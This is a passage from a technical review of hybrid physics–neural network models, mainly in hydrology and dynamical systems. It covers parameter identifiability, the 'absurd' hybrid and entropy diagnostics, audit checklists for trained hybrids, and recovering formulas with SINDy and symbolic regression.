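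Adding a network does not always do much harm. Loman and Baker tested the pair of substances that promote each other's production, using 20 measurement times. They compared a network with the correct formula for f, whose parameters training still had to find. The table shows the average distance between the learned curves:

| Measured | Noise | Correct formula, fitted parameters | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
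| X only | 10% | 1.01 | 8.70 |
| X and Y | 10% | 0.0006 | 0.129 |
| X and Y | 30% | 0.0006 | 0.161 |

Measuring the second substance reduced the network's spread by a factor of 67, while tripling the noise barely increased it. The decay rate's profile was almost as narrow with the network as with the formula. Loman and Baker therefore describe the network's disadvantage as small. That is fair for the decay rate, but the curves still varied over 200 times as much as with the formula. The problem with measuring only X was practical rather than structural, since 80 measurements with 1% noise were enough to recover both the decay rate and the function.

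Using a network added much more uncertainty in a model of an insect population with eggs, larvae and adults. The network replaced the formula for how crowding kills larvae, and the modellers measured larvae and adults but not eggs. They varied the data from 30 measurement times with 7% noise to 100 with 1% noise. The egg-laying rate, the mortality curve and the predicted number of eggs were all much less certain with the network than with the correct formula. More data improved the mortality curve faster than the egg-laying rate, so a model that passes one check may still fail another.

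A third model contained two unknown functions. The decay rate remained well constrained when networks replaced both, and Loman and Baker conclude from their plots that replacing one function had little effect on the other. But in their distance measurements, the spread of the second function rose from less than 0.001 to 1.06 when a network replaced only the first, even though the second function's formula was still known. A few outlying copies could account for this, but the increase is a reason to check every unknown again after adding a network.

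### Constraints on the learned function

Basic knowledge about the function a network represents can rule out many of the parameter values that the network would otherwise allow. In the drainage example, requiring N never to decrease as x rises would exclude θ = 0.2, where N = −0.3x, but not θ = 0.9. Requiring N to level off at high x would exclude both, because (θ − 0.5)x levels off only at θ = 0.5. This works only if the requirement is true and the data include high values of x.

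Loman and Baker tested such constraints on a chain of four substances, each of which represses production of the next, and measured only the last one. Without constraints, the average distance between the learned curves was 3.66 × 10¹³. Forcing the function to decrease reduced this distance to 7.41, and adding the correct upper and lower limits reduced it to 0.744. Both constrained versions did better than the correct formula with fitted parameters, for which the distance was 10.4.

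That comparison favours the network, because the formula did not receive the same limits and modellers rarely know limits exactly. In the Goodwin oscillator, the constraints made the learned function more consistent but did not narrow the profile of the decay rate. Constraints are still the most informative remedy when experts can justify them, because they add knowledge about the system rather than a general preference for small networks.

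### Holding the physics near a first estimate

Another approach is to fit the physical model first and then limit how far its parameters can move once the network joins in. Hassaballa and Lazar (2026), in *PE-MHL*, add this penalty to the forecast error:

λ × (θ − θ_first)²

Without the penalty, the two parts of the hybrid behaved as inverses of each other, so their total fitted the data but neither part had a meaningful shape. With the penalty, the base model kept its original shape and the network learned the remaining error. However, the base model in this test was a cubic polynomial fitted to an artificial curve, so the experiment shows that the penalty preserves a first estimate but does not show whether that estimate is physically correct.

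*Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) goes further by freezing the physical part before training the network. It warns that the inferred values are "effective parameters", which make the physical part useful in the hybrid but do not estimate the true parameter values.

In the cubic example, fitting −θx alone to the rates of change gives θ = 0.56, so both methods would keep the same error as APHYNITY. The methods are more useful when the first estimate comes from a separate source, such as a laboratory measurement of the drainage rate.

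### Sharpness-aware training

The size penalty is hard to apply when the network does more than add its output to the physics, such as when it converts a simulated angle into an image. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) proposes a method that does not depend on the hybrid's design. The method assumes that a network can compensate for a wrong θ only with very particular weights, so small changes to them would spoil the fit.

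Each training step first moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error most. It computes the gradient of the error there, returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to update both the weights and θ. This favours weights that keep the error low even when they change slightly. The first move leaves θ unchanged, because the data can determine θ only if the error is sensitive to it.

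Takeishi compared the method with a penalty on the network's contribution. For the first three systems, this was the size penalty from APHYNITY. For the others, it was a penalty on the difference between the hybrid and its physical part alone. The table shows the average error in θ, in each parameter's own units:

| System | Penalty on the network's contribution | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
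| Pendulum | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Duffing oscillator | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Pendulum in images | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.044 | 0.022 |

The Duffing oscillator is a spring whose force includes a cubic term. The physical part had only the linear term, as in the cubic example above, and the size penalty gave a poor estimate of its coefficient. For the ordinary pendulum, the size penalty gave the best estimate of θ, but its forecast error was about five times that of sharpness-aware training. So a method that estimates the parameter well may not give the best forecast.

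The results support sharpness-aware training for complicated hybrids, but the true parameter value may not be the one that leaves the network the simplest task. Takeishi acknowledges that the method may not find the correct value. The wind-tunnel result is less certain than the simulated ones because the true parameter is unknown, so the error is measured against a value suggested by the dataset's creators.

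### Choosing a network that the data can support

In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) limit the network's size instead of penalising its output. They write each candidate network as a formula inside the physical equations, so its weights become ordinary parameters. They fit only networks small enough to leave at least four measurements per parameter, and calculate a confidence interval for every parameter, including the weights. They then rank the candidates by fit, size and uncertainty, and can remove weights that are both small and poorly determined.

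In one test, they inferred a changing transmission rate from the number of infected people in a simulated epidemic. Their selected model had 8 parameters and recovered the transmission rate with an error of 0.16%. A conventional hybrid with 34 parameters fitted the infected numbers with an error of at most 1.10%, but its error in the transmission rate was 20.35%. The fitting method probably mattered as well as the model's size, because the conventional procedure was less accurate on the transmission rate even with an equally small network.

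The type of data mattered even more. With 60 measurements of one epidemic, the widest confidence interval in the small model was 1,757% of the parameter's value. It fell to 474% with 80 measurements of the same epidemic, and to 17% when the 80 measurements were split between two epidemics with different starting conditions. Hydrologists can't choose a river's starting conditions, but they can include droughts, floods and different basins in the training data.

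Loman and Baker consider standard identifiability methods uninformative when applied to a network's weights, because different weights can produce the same function. A wide interval for a weight is therefore weak evidence that the function is uncertain. Narrow intervals are more useful, but they apply only to the chosen network, and a larger network might fit the same data with a different function.

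### The order of the checks

An auditor should start with the checks that need no training, because no amount of fitting can repair a structural fault.

1. **Examine the equations.** For each physical parameter, work out whether the network could cancel a change in it. The risk is highest when the network adds to the same equation and receives the same variables. If it can cancel the change, the modeller needs to measure another variable, fix the parameter from a separate experiment, restrict the network's inputs or impose a defensible constraint.
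2. **Try the method on artificial data.** Generate data from known parameters, with the same measured variables, noise and number of measurements as the real record. If training cannot recover the parameters here, its estimates from real data are not reliable.
3. **Fit the physical model alone.** If the data do not determine its parameters without a network, adding one is unlikely to help. If a parameter changes greatly when the network joins in, either the physical model was incomplete or the network is compensating.
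4. **Calculate profiles for the parameters that users will interpret.** Leave out the size penalty. This is practical for small hybrids like those of Loman and Baker, whose networks have at most 12 hidden units. For a large river-flow LSTM, retraining at a few widely spaced values of θ is a cheaper substitute.
5. **Compare many trained copies.** Vary the starting values of both the network and the physical parameters, and compare the learned functions only where there are data. This should come before any attempt to turn a learned function into a formula.
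6. **Add a penalty only after these checks, and vary it.** Repeat the fit with different penalty strengths and different parts of the data. If θ moves from 0.56 to 0.74 when the range of x widens, the modeller should report it as an effective parameter for that dataset and not as a property of the system.

A hybrid that passes all six checks can still have the wrong equations around the network, so the auditor also needs to compare its internal quantities with measurements that were not used in training.

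## Checking whether a trained hybrid still follows its physical model

A hybrid can satisfy every equation in its physical model and still misdescribe the basin. Suppose the one-reservoir model holds 100 mm on a day when the gauge records a flow of 8 mm. With k = 20 days the model would release only 5 mm, so training pushes the network towards k = 12.5 days, because 100/12.5 = 8. But the basin may still be draining with k = 20 days, while the other 3 mm is rain that ran straight off the surface into the river. The model has no path for this runoff, so the network lowers k to match the total flow.

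The simulated storage is still correct. In the model, the store gains 5 mm of rain and loses 2 mm to the air and 8 mm to the river, which leaves 95 mm. In the basin, only 2 mm of the rain enters the store, which then loses 2 mm to the air and 5 mm to the river and also ends at 95 mm. If the next day is dry, the basin releases 95/20 = 4.75 mm, so the network has to return k to 20. The missing process shows up only as a drop in k whenever it rains hard.

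### An absurd model that forecasts well

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested how far this kind of compensation can go. They built three hybrids for British rivers, trained them on flow records from 1980 to 1997 and tested them on 1998 to 2008. In each hybrid, an LSTM set every parameter of a physical model anew each day, within fixed ranges. The physical models were:

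- **Realistic:** a slightly altered HBV with stores for snow, soil water, fast flow, intermediate flow and slow groundwater flow, and eight parameters.
- **One bucket:** a single linear reservoir with two parameters, k (from 1 to 500 days) and a factor from 0 to 1.5 that multiplies evapotranspiration.
- **Absurd:** a deliberately implausible model, which they named "NonSense". Rain and meltwater go first into the groundwater store, then into the intermediate store, and only then into the soil, which releases them to the river. There is no fast path.

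The table gives medians over 669 basins. The last column compares each hybrid's simulated soil moisture with the ERA5-Land reanalysis.

| Physical model | NSE of the physical model alone | NSE of the hybrid | Correlation of the hybrid's soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| One bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Absurd | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

An LSTM without any physical model had a median NSE of 0.87. The realistic model outperformed the absurd one by 0.25 when each ran alone, but by only 0.04 when each was combined with an LSTM. The absurd hybrid outperformed the realistic physical model on its own in 60% of basins, although Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had calibrated the physical model separately for each basin and kept the better of two calibrations.

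The permitted parameter ranges explain why one bucket was enough. With k anywhere from 1 to 500 days, a store of 100 mm can release between 0.2 and 100 mm in a day, so the rule Q = S/k excludes almost no flow the river might have. The bucket still imposes a water balance, but the network can adjust that too through the factor on evapotranspiration. This freedom may be one reason the one-bucket hybrid scored slightly higher than the realistic one.

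In the absurd hybrid, training pushed the storage constants of the first two stores to their lower limits, which shortened the delay before water reached the soil. These limits may therefore have restricted the hybrid more than its structure did, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues think wider ranges could have raised its score further.

Dams and withdrawals do not explain the results. In 60 near-natural basins large enough for daily data, the realistic hybrid scored 0.87, the one-bucket hybrid 0.88 and the absurd hybrid 0.82. The LSTM scored 0.88 and the realistic physical model 0.76.

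The water balance did constrain the forecasts in some basins, but it made them worse. The realistic hybrid had a negative NSE in 44 basins, compared with only 3 for the LSTM. The physical model alone also did worst in 37 of those 44, which suggests faulty input data. A hybrid that conserves water cannot add rain or snow that the gauges missed, whereas an LSTM can learn to correct for it. The hybrid's failure therefore gives an auditor a reason to inspect the rain gauges for a problem that the LSTM's good score would have hidden.

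Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against using the accuracy of such hybrids to choose between physical models. Without the absurd hybrid for comparison, a reader could easily have taken the realistic hybrid's score of 0.84 as evidence for its equations.

### Soil moisture as evidence

Supporters of hybrids often point to untrained variables as evidence. These are physical quantities that a hybrid computes without receiving measurements of them. For soil moisture, one such variable, the correlation with ERA5-Land was 0.86 for the realistic hybrid and 0.85 for the absurd one, so the test barely distinguishes a sensible arrangement of stores from a senseless one. The realistic physical model also scored 0.86 without any network, and a linear probe on an ordinary LSTM scored 0.90.

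Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the high scores to rain and evapotranspiration, which largely determine soil moisture and are inputs to all the models. The water balance weakens the test further. If two one-store models start with the same storage, receive the same rain, lose the same evapotranspiration and predict the flow correctly, they must end with the same storage, whatever rule each uses to release water. In the opening example, the model with the wrong k had exactly the right storage. A hybrid with several stores can divide the water between them wrongly, but the same balance applies to its total storage.

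A referee also objected that correlation, which Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had used, is a weak measure for seasonal data. They replied that they wanted to compare the timing of changes rather than the level. That is a reasonable aim, but a seasonal cycle alone can produce a high correlation. Lees and colleagues ran controls for their probe that used another basin's cell states or shifted the cell states by 180 days. These controls would be just as useful for a hybrid's stores.

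Correctly predicting a variable the model wasn't trained on is strong evidence only if a wrong model would get that variable wrong. The split of river flow between fast runoff and groundwater is a better test than total storage. In the opening example, the model attributes all 8 mm to the slow store, when 3 mm was surface runoff. An independent estimate of the two shares, for example from water chemistry, would expose the error.

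Some evidence suggests that the network used the realistic model's soil store as intended. The store's contents in the hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with those in the physical model alone. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that the hybrid stayed partly interpretable, but their evidence covers the soil store, not how water was divided among the other stores.

They also plotted four of the daily parameters in two basins. In basin 15016, the soil's capacity and its exponent β rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones, so more water passed through the soil in wet periods. The groundwater constant also varied with the seasons, making drainage slower in dry periods. This is plausible because dry soil conducts water less well.

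In basin 9002, most of the parameters changed abruptly from day to day. The LSTM had raised the NSE there from 0.73 to 0.90, a gain four times as large as in basin 15016. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that the rapid changes compensate for processes missing from the physical model. A soil's capacity to hold water doesn't really change overnight, so these values cannot describe the soil.

The same referee suggested two other causes, biased weather data and the averaging of varied terrain into a single set of stores. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues agreed that all three causes were likely and that their experiment could not separate them. An unstable parameter is therefore a sign that the network is compensating for something, but it does not show what.

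### Measuring compensation with entropy

Looking at plots is slow and subjective when there are hundreds of basins. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, who include three members of the 2024 team, therefore looked for a number that measures how much the network has to do. They first tried it on artificial data from a known model:

dS/dt = P − α × ET − Q

Q = S^β/k

with α = 0.8, β = 1.2 and k = 24.0. They ran this model on the rain and evapotranspiration records of five British basins, then trained several hybrids on the resulting flow. All of them fitted it almost perfectly, so accuracy could not show which one had the right equations.

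The values that the LSTM gives the physical parameters can show whether a hybrid still follows its physical model. In the hybrid with the correct equations, the LSTM kept all three parameters nearly constant at their true values. Another hybrid had an unnecessary fourth parameter, a minimum storage below which no water flows out. Its LSTM set this threshold to zero, which restored the correct model, and again found the true values of the other three.

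A hybrid with the linear rule Q = S/k in place of the power law behaved differently. Its k rose at low flow and fell at high flow because the network was varying k to make up for the missing exponent. To match the true store, k has to equal S/Q, which is 24/S^0.2, or 13.2 days when the store holds 20 mm and 8.3 days when it holds 200 mm.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measured this movement with entropy:

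H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p is the distribution of a value over all the days. If a value is spread evenly over an interval of width w, its entropy is log w nats. For a parameter rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the entropy is 0 if its values evenly cover the whole range, −2.3 if they cover a tenth of it and −4.6 if they cover a hundredth. Lower entropy means the value varies less.

Parameter entropy gives misleading comparisons between models with different numbers of parameters. Suppose two independent parameters each vary over a tenth of their range, for a joint entropy of −4.6. Adding a useless third parameter that varies over only a hundredth of its range lowers the total to −9.2, even though the other two vary as much as before. This is why the hybrid with the unnecessary threshold had a lower parameter entropy than the correct one in the artificial test.

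Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore applied the measure to the LSTM's hidden state, which has the same number of entries in every model they compared. They estimated its entropy from the distances between days:

H ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(m) + log c_d + (d/N) × Σ log ρᵢ

N is the number of days, d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and ρᵢ is the distance from day i's hidden state to its m-th nearest neighbour among the other days. ψ is the digamma function and c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The terms containing ψ and c_d are the same for all the networks in a comparison. If a network's hidden state moves widely, the distances ρᵢ are large, so its entropy is high.

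For comparison, they also measured the entropy of an LSTM that predicted the flow without a physical model. They infer that the physical model handles part of the prediction if a hybrid's network has lower entropy than this LSTM, and that the network is compensating for the physical model if its entropy is higher. This worked well on the artificial data. The correct hybrid had the lowest entropy, the one with the unnecessary threshold was also lower than the LSTM, and the hybrids that could not reproduce the true equations were higher.

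### Bypassed stores in real basins

The results were very different on real data from 671 British basins. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of them. The medians were:

| Model | Median entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| LSTM alone | −151.2 |
| Absurd hybrid | −128.2 |
| Realistic hybrid | −113.1 |
| One-bucket hybrid | −111.0 |

The hidden state has 64 entries, so doubling every distance adds 64 × log 2, or about 44 nats. The 23-nat gap between the LSTM and the absurd hybrid therefore corresponds to distances about 43% larger, and the 40-nat gap for the one-bucket hybrid corresponds to distances about 87% larger.

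If entropy is interpreted as in the artificial test, the physical models made the network's task harder in most basins. The realistic hybrid had the lowest entropy of the four models in only 8 basins, and all three hybrids had lower entropy than the LSTM in only 11. The absurd model should have needed the most compensation, but it did in only one basin.

To find out why, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined basin 73014, where the absurd hybrid had the lowest entropy of all. They found that its LSTM had made two of the three stores almost irrelevant. It varied the groundwater constant so that the contents of the groundwater store hardly changed, which meant the store released water about as fast as it received it.

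The LSTM bypassed the soil store in another way. As in HBV, the soil passes on a fraction (S_soil/capacity)^β of the incoming water, which is only a quarter when the soil is half full and β = 2. But the LSTM varied the capacity to closely match the soil's water content. If both are 80 mm, the fraction equals 1 and all the incoming water passes through. The capacity averaged 83.5 mm in the hybrid, compared with 398.6 mm in the physical model calibrated alone. This left roughly a single store with a delay.

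The realistic hybrid had also changed in the same basin. Its LSTM did not use the groundwater store and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. The physical model alone was accurate there, and the hybrid's forecast looked much the same as the physical model's. A user who compared only the two flow curves would have concluded that the hybrid still worked like the original model, and would have misread its groundwater store.

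Álvarez Chaves and colleagues see some promise in bypassed stores, because they may reveal a simpler model that suits the basin better. That is plausible for the artificial data, where the network removed a threshold that the true system did not have. But in a real basin, a bypassed groundwater store may only mean that daily flow records contain too little information about groundwater.

### Why low entropy does not vindicate the physics

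The absurd hybrid is the best evidence against reading low entropy as a sign of correct physics. A structure can have low entropy because it is right, or because the network can easily turn it into something else. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking the parameters whenever entropy is low. Nearly constant parameters suggest that the network leaves the physical model largely intact, while parameters that cancel the behaviour of a store mean that the network is overriding it.

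High entropy is equally ambiguous. In another experiment, they let the LSTM vary only β in the realistic model and kept the other seven parameters fixed. The network could no longer bypass stores by changing their constants from day to day, so this hybrid should have stayed closer to its physical model. Yet its entropy was clearly higher than that of the hybrid with eight varying parameters. They attribute this to the LSTM having to correct the whole model through a single parameter. If so, entropy measures how hard a model structure is to correct, and it can rise as the physics constrains the LSTM more tightly.

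An anonymous referee made a related objection in *Review for HESS manuscript*, writing that "Entropy measures variability, not correctness." Noisy data or a basin that truly changes could also require a more active network. Alvarez Chaves, in *Reply to RC2 'Comment on egusphere-2025-1699'*, answered that the measure is a diagnostic tool and not a score for selecting models, and that comparing it with a pure LSTM in the same basin accounts for how difficult the data are. The comparison does help with noise that affects both networks equally, but not with errors such as missing rain, which an LSTM can compensate for and a model that conserves water cannot.

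Entropy also depends on the scale of the hidden state. If one network's hidden values were half as large as another's and its output weights twice as large, the two would give the same forecast, but their entropies would differ by 44 nats, more than the gap between the LSTM and any of the hybrids. There is no strong reason to expect the same scale, because the LSTM's output layer produces a flow while the hybrids' output layers produce parameters. In their review of the study by Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang asked whether the results would hold with a different number of hidden units or type of network. Retraining each model with several sizes and random starts would be a sensible minimum before relying on a difference in entropy.

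The artificial test compared equally accurate models, but the real hybrids differed in accuracy. A less accurate network might have low entropy only because it does less. The explanation for basin 73014 is more convincing than the overall ranking because it is based on the behaviour of particular stores, which anyone can check.

### The case for hybrids

Feng, Shen and others who develop these hybrids can fairly object that both British studies mainly tested hybrids in which every parameter is dynamic, a design Feng and colleagues had advised against in 2022. A later global study, *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, evaluated its basin-scale HBV hybrid with only static parameters. A network that sets each capacity once cannot adjust that capacity from day to day to follow the soil's contents, so it cannot bypass the soil as the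 absurd hybrid did.

Feng and colleagues also argue that named stores and flows let modellers train or check a model against several kinds of observation. The anonymous referee asked whether the absurd hybrid would still perform as well if it had to match soil moisture, snow and evapotranspiration as well as river flow. Alvarez Chaves left this for future work. It is probably the most important missing experiment, because a hybrid that can match river flow alone may fail to match all four.

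Static parameters do not guarantee that a hybrid is interpretable. Poudel and Steinschneider (2026), in *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, studied hybrids that run 16 copies of HBV side by side. In a published review of their work, Eduardo Acuña Espinoza pointed out that such a model has 320 parameters and perhaps 48 to 64 stores, and asked what anyone could tell a stakeholder from them beyond "there is a lot of snow". He suggested that interpretability might be oversold, even for simpler hybrids.

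Poudel and Steinschneider agreed that a claim of full interpretability would go too far, but they defended a partial one. The model conserves water, its soil moisture and evapotranspiration often correlate well with satellite data, and forecasters can use its simulated water stores to explain that wet soil or melting snow had made a basin prone to flooding. If the parameters are truly static, hydrologists can also apply the diagnostic methods they have developed over decades for ordinary physical models.

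The correlations are weak evidence for this defence, because the absurd hybrid also matched soil moisture. The argument about static parameters is stronger because it concerns what the network can do. The developers themselves treat the question as open. *Differentiable modelling to unify machine learning and physical models for geosciences* (Shen, Appling and colleagues, 2023) lists verifying the physical significance of outputs among the tasks for future work.

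The evidence against hybrids is also narrow. Both studies used British basins, few of which get much snow, so the results are weak evidence on whether a hybrid's snow store still represents stored snow. Both also trained their models only on river flow. Some of the same researchers are now working on wider comparisons in the University of Stuttgart's *UNI-BENCH* project.

### Checking a trained hybrid

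An auditor should begin by plotting every parameter and store over several years, which requires no retraining. The warning signs are a storage constant that drops with each storm, a parameter stuck at the edge of its range, a store whose contents never change, and a capacity that rises and falls with the store's contents. Plotting k against storage also helps. If the points form a smooth curve, the outflow rule probably has the wrong shape, as in the artificial test. If k depends on the day's rain instead, a fast path may be missing.

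Next, the auditor can replace each varying parameter with its average and run the model again. If the flow forecast hardly changes, the variation was unnecessary and the fixed value is easier to defend. If the forecast gets much worse, its accuracy depends on the network's daily corrections. Poudel and Steinschneider ran a similar test on an LSTM that produced a new parameter set for each window of weather. Using only the last set gave the same accuracy as letting the sets vary, so they attribute the variation to equifinality rather than to real changes in the basins. They do not extend this conclusion to hybrids trained with daily parameters.

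The auditor should compare the hybrid with measurements of several variables it was not trained on, looking at the seasonal cycle and the departures from it separately. The auditor should also run the same comparison on the physical model alone. If the physical model matches the measurements equally well, as it did for soil moisture in Britain, the hybrid's score is not evidence in favour of the network's parameters.

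The remaining checks require retraining. Training a pure LSTM on the same data shows how much accuracy is possible without any physics, and training a hybrid with an absurd physical structure shows how much the network can compensate for a bad structure. The absurd hybrid should have the same network, the same number of dynamic parameters and equally wide parameter ranges as the hybrid being checked, and it must be able to produce a plausible flow. A referee of the 2024 study proposed the rule Q = c × P, with c set by the network each day, but this rule would fail for a trivial reason, because it gives no flow on dry days.

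If the absurd hybrid matches the realistic one on both flow and the untrained variables, the results do not support the realistic structure. The developer should then fix the values of some parameters or add training targets and try again. If the absurd hybrid fails to match on one variable, such as the share of groundwater in the flow, that is the variable worth reporting.

Modellers can run a similar control on the inputs. Poudel and Steinschneider replaced the basins' physical attributes with meaningless values. The hybrid still predicted later years accurately in the basins it was trained on, so it was probably using the attributes to recognise each basin. In new basins, its score fell from 0.62 with the real attributes to 0.42. Acuña Espinoza takes this drop as evidence that the network had learned something meaningful from the real attributes. Poudel and Steinschneider think it had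 mainly learned where the basins are, because latitude and longitude alone worked about as well as 30 physical attributes. So a network that receives a basin's clay content has not necessarily learned how clay affects drainage.

An intervention test is still necessary. The anonymous referee argued that physical equations can guarantee that warming increases evaporation and that entropy does not measure this guarantee, and Alvarez Chaves agreed about entropy. But a dynamic parameter can undo the guarantee. In the one-bucket hybrid, suppose that warming raises the evapotranspiration input from 2 to 3 mm a day. If the LSTM responds to the higher temperature by lowering its multiplying factor from 1 to 0.67, the model still loses only about 2 mm a day and river flow does not fall. The auditor should run the model twice on a warmed weather record, once with the parameters free to respond and once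 with them held at the values they took under the original weather. The difference between the two runs is the network's contribution to the response. Tests like those in *HydroTuring* suit hybrids well because hybrids can report their stores and evapotranspiration, which allows checks that are impossible when a model reports only river flow.

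## Turning the learned part into a formula

The neural term is a small black box even in a well-behaved hybrid. If a network g(S) replaces the outflow rule Q = S/k, a user can plot the learned curve but can't tell what it will do above the highest storage in the record. If the formula 0.05 × S reproduces the curve, a hydrologist will recognise a linear reservoir with k = 20 days. Modellers mainly find such formulas with sparse regression, which picks a few terms from a list they supply, or symbolic regression, which also searches for the form of the terms.

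### Choosing terms from a library

The best-known form of sparse regression is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced in *Discovering governing equations from data*. They assume that the equations of most physical systems have only a few terms. The modeller needs measurements of the system's state, its rate of change at each measurement, and a library of candidate terms such as x, x² and sin x. The algorithm then works as follows:

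1. Evaluate every candidate term at every measurement.
2. Use least squares to find the coefficients that best reproduce the rates. With noisy data, nearly all of them will be non-zero.
3. Set every coefficient smaller in size than a threshold λ to zero.
4. Refit the remaining terms by least squares.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set of terms stops changing.

Suppose a population x changes at rates of 0.5, 0 and −1.5 when x is 1, 2 and 3, and the library contains x and x². Least squares finds an exact fit:

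dx/dt = x − 0.5x²

The population grows when it is small and settles at 2. Now suppose that an error changes the middle rate from 0 to 0.1. The damage depends on the library:

| Library | Rate at x = 2 | Fitted dx/dt |
|---|---|---|
| x, x² | 0 | x − 0.5x² |
| x, x² | 0.1 | 1.07x − 0.52x² |
| 1, x, x² | 0.1 | −0.3 + 1.4x − 0.6x² |

With two candidate terms, the coefficients change slightly and the population settles at 2.05. Adding a constant to the library introduces a spurious term into the formula. The resulting formula fits all three rates perfectly, but it predicts that a population below 0.24 will die out, whereas the true equation predicts growth from any small positive size.

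A threshold of 0.4 removes the constant, and refitting gives 1.07x − 0.52x². A threshold of 0.2 keeps the constant, and one of 0.55 removes the constant, then x², then x, leaving no equation. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing on held-out data and choosing the threshold at which adding more terms barely improves accuracy. The right threshold also depends on the units. Counting the population in units a tenth as large turns the true equation into X − 0.05X², so a threshold of 0.1 would delete a correct term. Modellers can avoid this by rescaling the library's columns to the same size.

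### Fitting a formula to a trained network

SINDy needs rates of change, which modellers usually have to calculate from noisy measurements. If two readings 0.1 days apart can each be wrong by 0.01, the calculated rate can be wrong by 0.2 per day. A hybrid avoids this step because training compares simulated states with measured ones. After training, the modeller can evaluate the network at as many states as needed and fit a formula to its output. This formula also needs to describe only the missing term, not the whole equation.

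The modeller can fit the formula with SINDy or with symbolic regression. A SINDy library of whole-number powers does not contain an outflow rule such as S^1.2/24, but symbolic regression could find it. PySR, a widely used program for symbolic regression, starts with random formulas, then changes, recombines and simplifies them and adjusts their constants. It favours formulas that are short and accurate. The search is slow and sensitive to noise, and Basiri and Nicholson (2026) warn in *AutoSINDy* that the resulting equations can become unstable when run forward in time.

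An early demonstration came from Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, who used the Lotka–Volterra equations for prey x and predators y:

dx/dt = 1.3x − 0.9xy

dy/dt = 0.8xy − 1.8y

In their main example, they had 61 measurements of the prey but only 6 of the predators. They gave the hybrid the prey's growth rate and the form of the predators' decline, and used a network for the rest. Sparse regression on the network's output kept only the xy terms, with coefficients of about 0.92 and 0.81. When they instead applied SINDy to interpolated predator data, it didn't recover an equation with an xy term under any of four interpolation methods. The comparison favours the hybrid because it was given part of each equation.

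Recovery was less reliable when they repeated a simpler version of the test, with 31 measurements of both populations and all the linear terms known. Across noise levels from 0.1% to 5%, the method found the missing terms in 50.4% of 498 runs. They had not tuned the method, so a higher rate may be possible. In most of the failed runs they plotted, a user who didn't know the true equations could not have seen from the fit that the method had failed.

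### The right terms

SINDy cannot find a term that is missing from its library. But if the library includes every plausible term, many of them will be nearly proportional to one another over the range of the data, and the regression cannot separate them. In one test in *FoundPDE* (2026), SINDy found the right terms in only 17 of 80 cases, even though the data had no noise. The test used a threshold rule from a standard software example and a library that included products of the variable and its derivatives.

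Basiri and Nicholson build the library automatically. They run PySR on small random subsets of the data, split the resulting formulas into terms, discard near-duplicates and pass the rest to a weak-form version of SINDy. This version multiplies the equation by smooth functions and integrates over time, which averages out noise and avoids calculating rates of change. On six simulated systems with noise of up to 20%, their method succeeded in 89.7% of runs, compared with at most 45.0% for the alternatives. At the highest noise level, it succeeded in 67.5%. They counted a run as successful if the equation had an R² above 0.99 on a new trajectory, which an equation with some wrong terms could also achieve. They also report that their method found more of the true terms than the alternatives at every noise level.

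### Noise and unmeasured variables

A trained network can filter noise from data before symbolic regression. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta, 2026) simulated a model of bacteria adapting to new nutrients and added 5% noise. Symbolic regression on the noisy data recovered one of the model's three equations. It recovered two when applied to the output of a network trained on about a tenth of the simulation.

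The third equation lost a term that averaged only 0.045, and its constant fell from 2.079 to 2.006, partly to compensate. The successful runs also depended on having a ready-made combination of two of the variables as an input. Without it, symbolic regression recovered only one equation even from noise-free data.

Chaotic systems are harder because small errors grow until the simulated path no longer resembles the measured one. Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, therefore add a correction during training:

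dx/dt = known terms + N(x) + K × (measured − simulated)

The correction pulls the simulation back towards the data and vanishes if the learned equation is exactly right and the data have no noise. If K is too large, however, the correction hides the network's errors. One test used the Rössler system, a standard chaotic example, with the equation dy/dt = x + 0.2y removed. SINDy, applied to the trained network's output, recovered both terms with coefficients of 1.01 and 0.17, and a final adjustment brought them to the true values of 1 and 0.2.

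They also tested a chaotic electrical circuit after adding noise five times as large as the signal to one of its three variables. The method found the right terms but the wrong coefficients. SINDy applied directly to the same data failed at all five settings tried, and at the three highest thresholds it dropped the noisy variable. They did not test the weak-form version of SINDy, which might have done better.

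Even very noisy measurements of a variable carry some information, but without any measurements of it, the equation may be undetermined. Loman and colleagues prove that a model whose equations are all learned is structurally identifiable only if every state variable is observable. Hybrids sometimes need fewer measurements because their known equations link the variables.

### Enough varied data

More measurements of the same conditions may add little. Suppose the modeller measures the population at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and the last rate is too high by 0.1. The fitted equation becomes 0.52x − 0.25x². The predicted population still settles near 2, but when small it grows only about half as fast as it should. With the wider spacing, the same error gives 0.96x − 0.48x².

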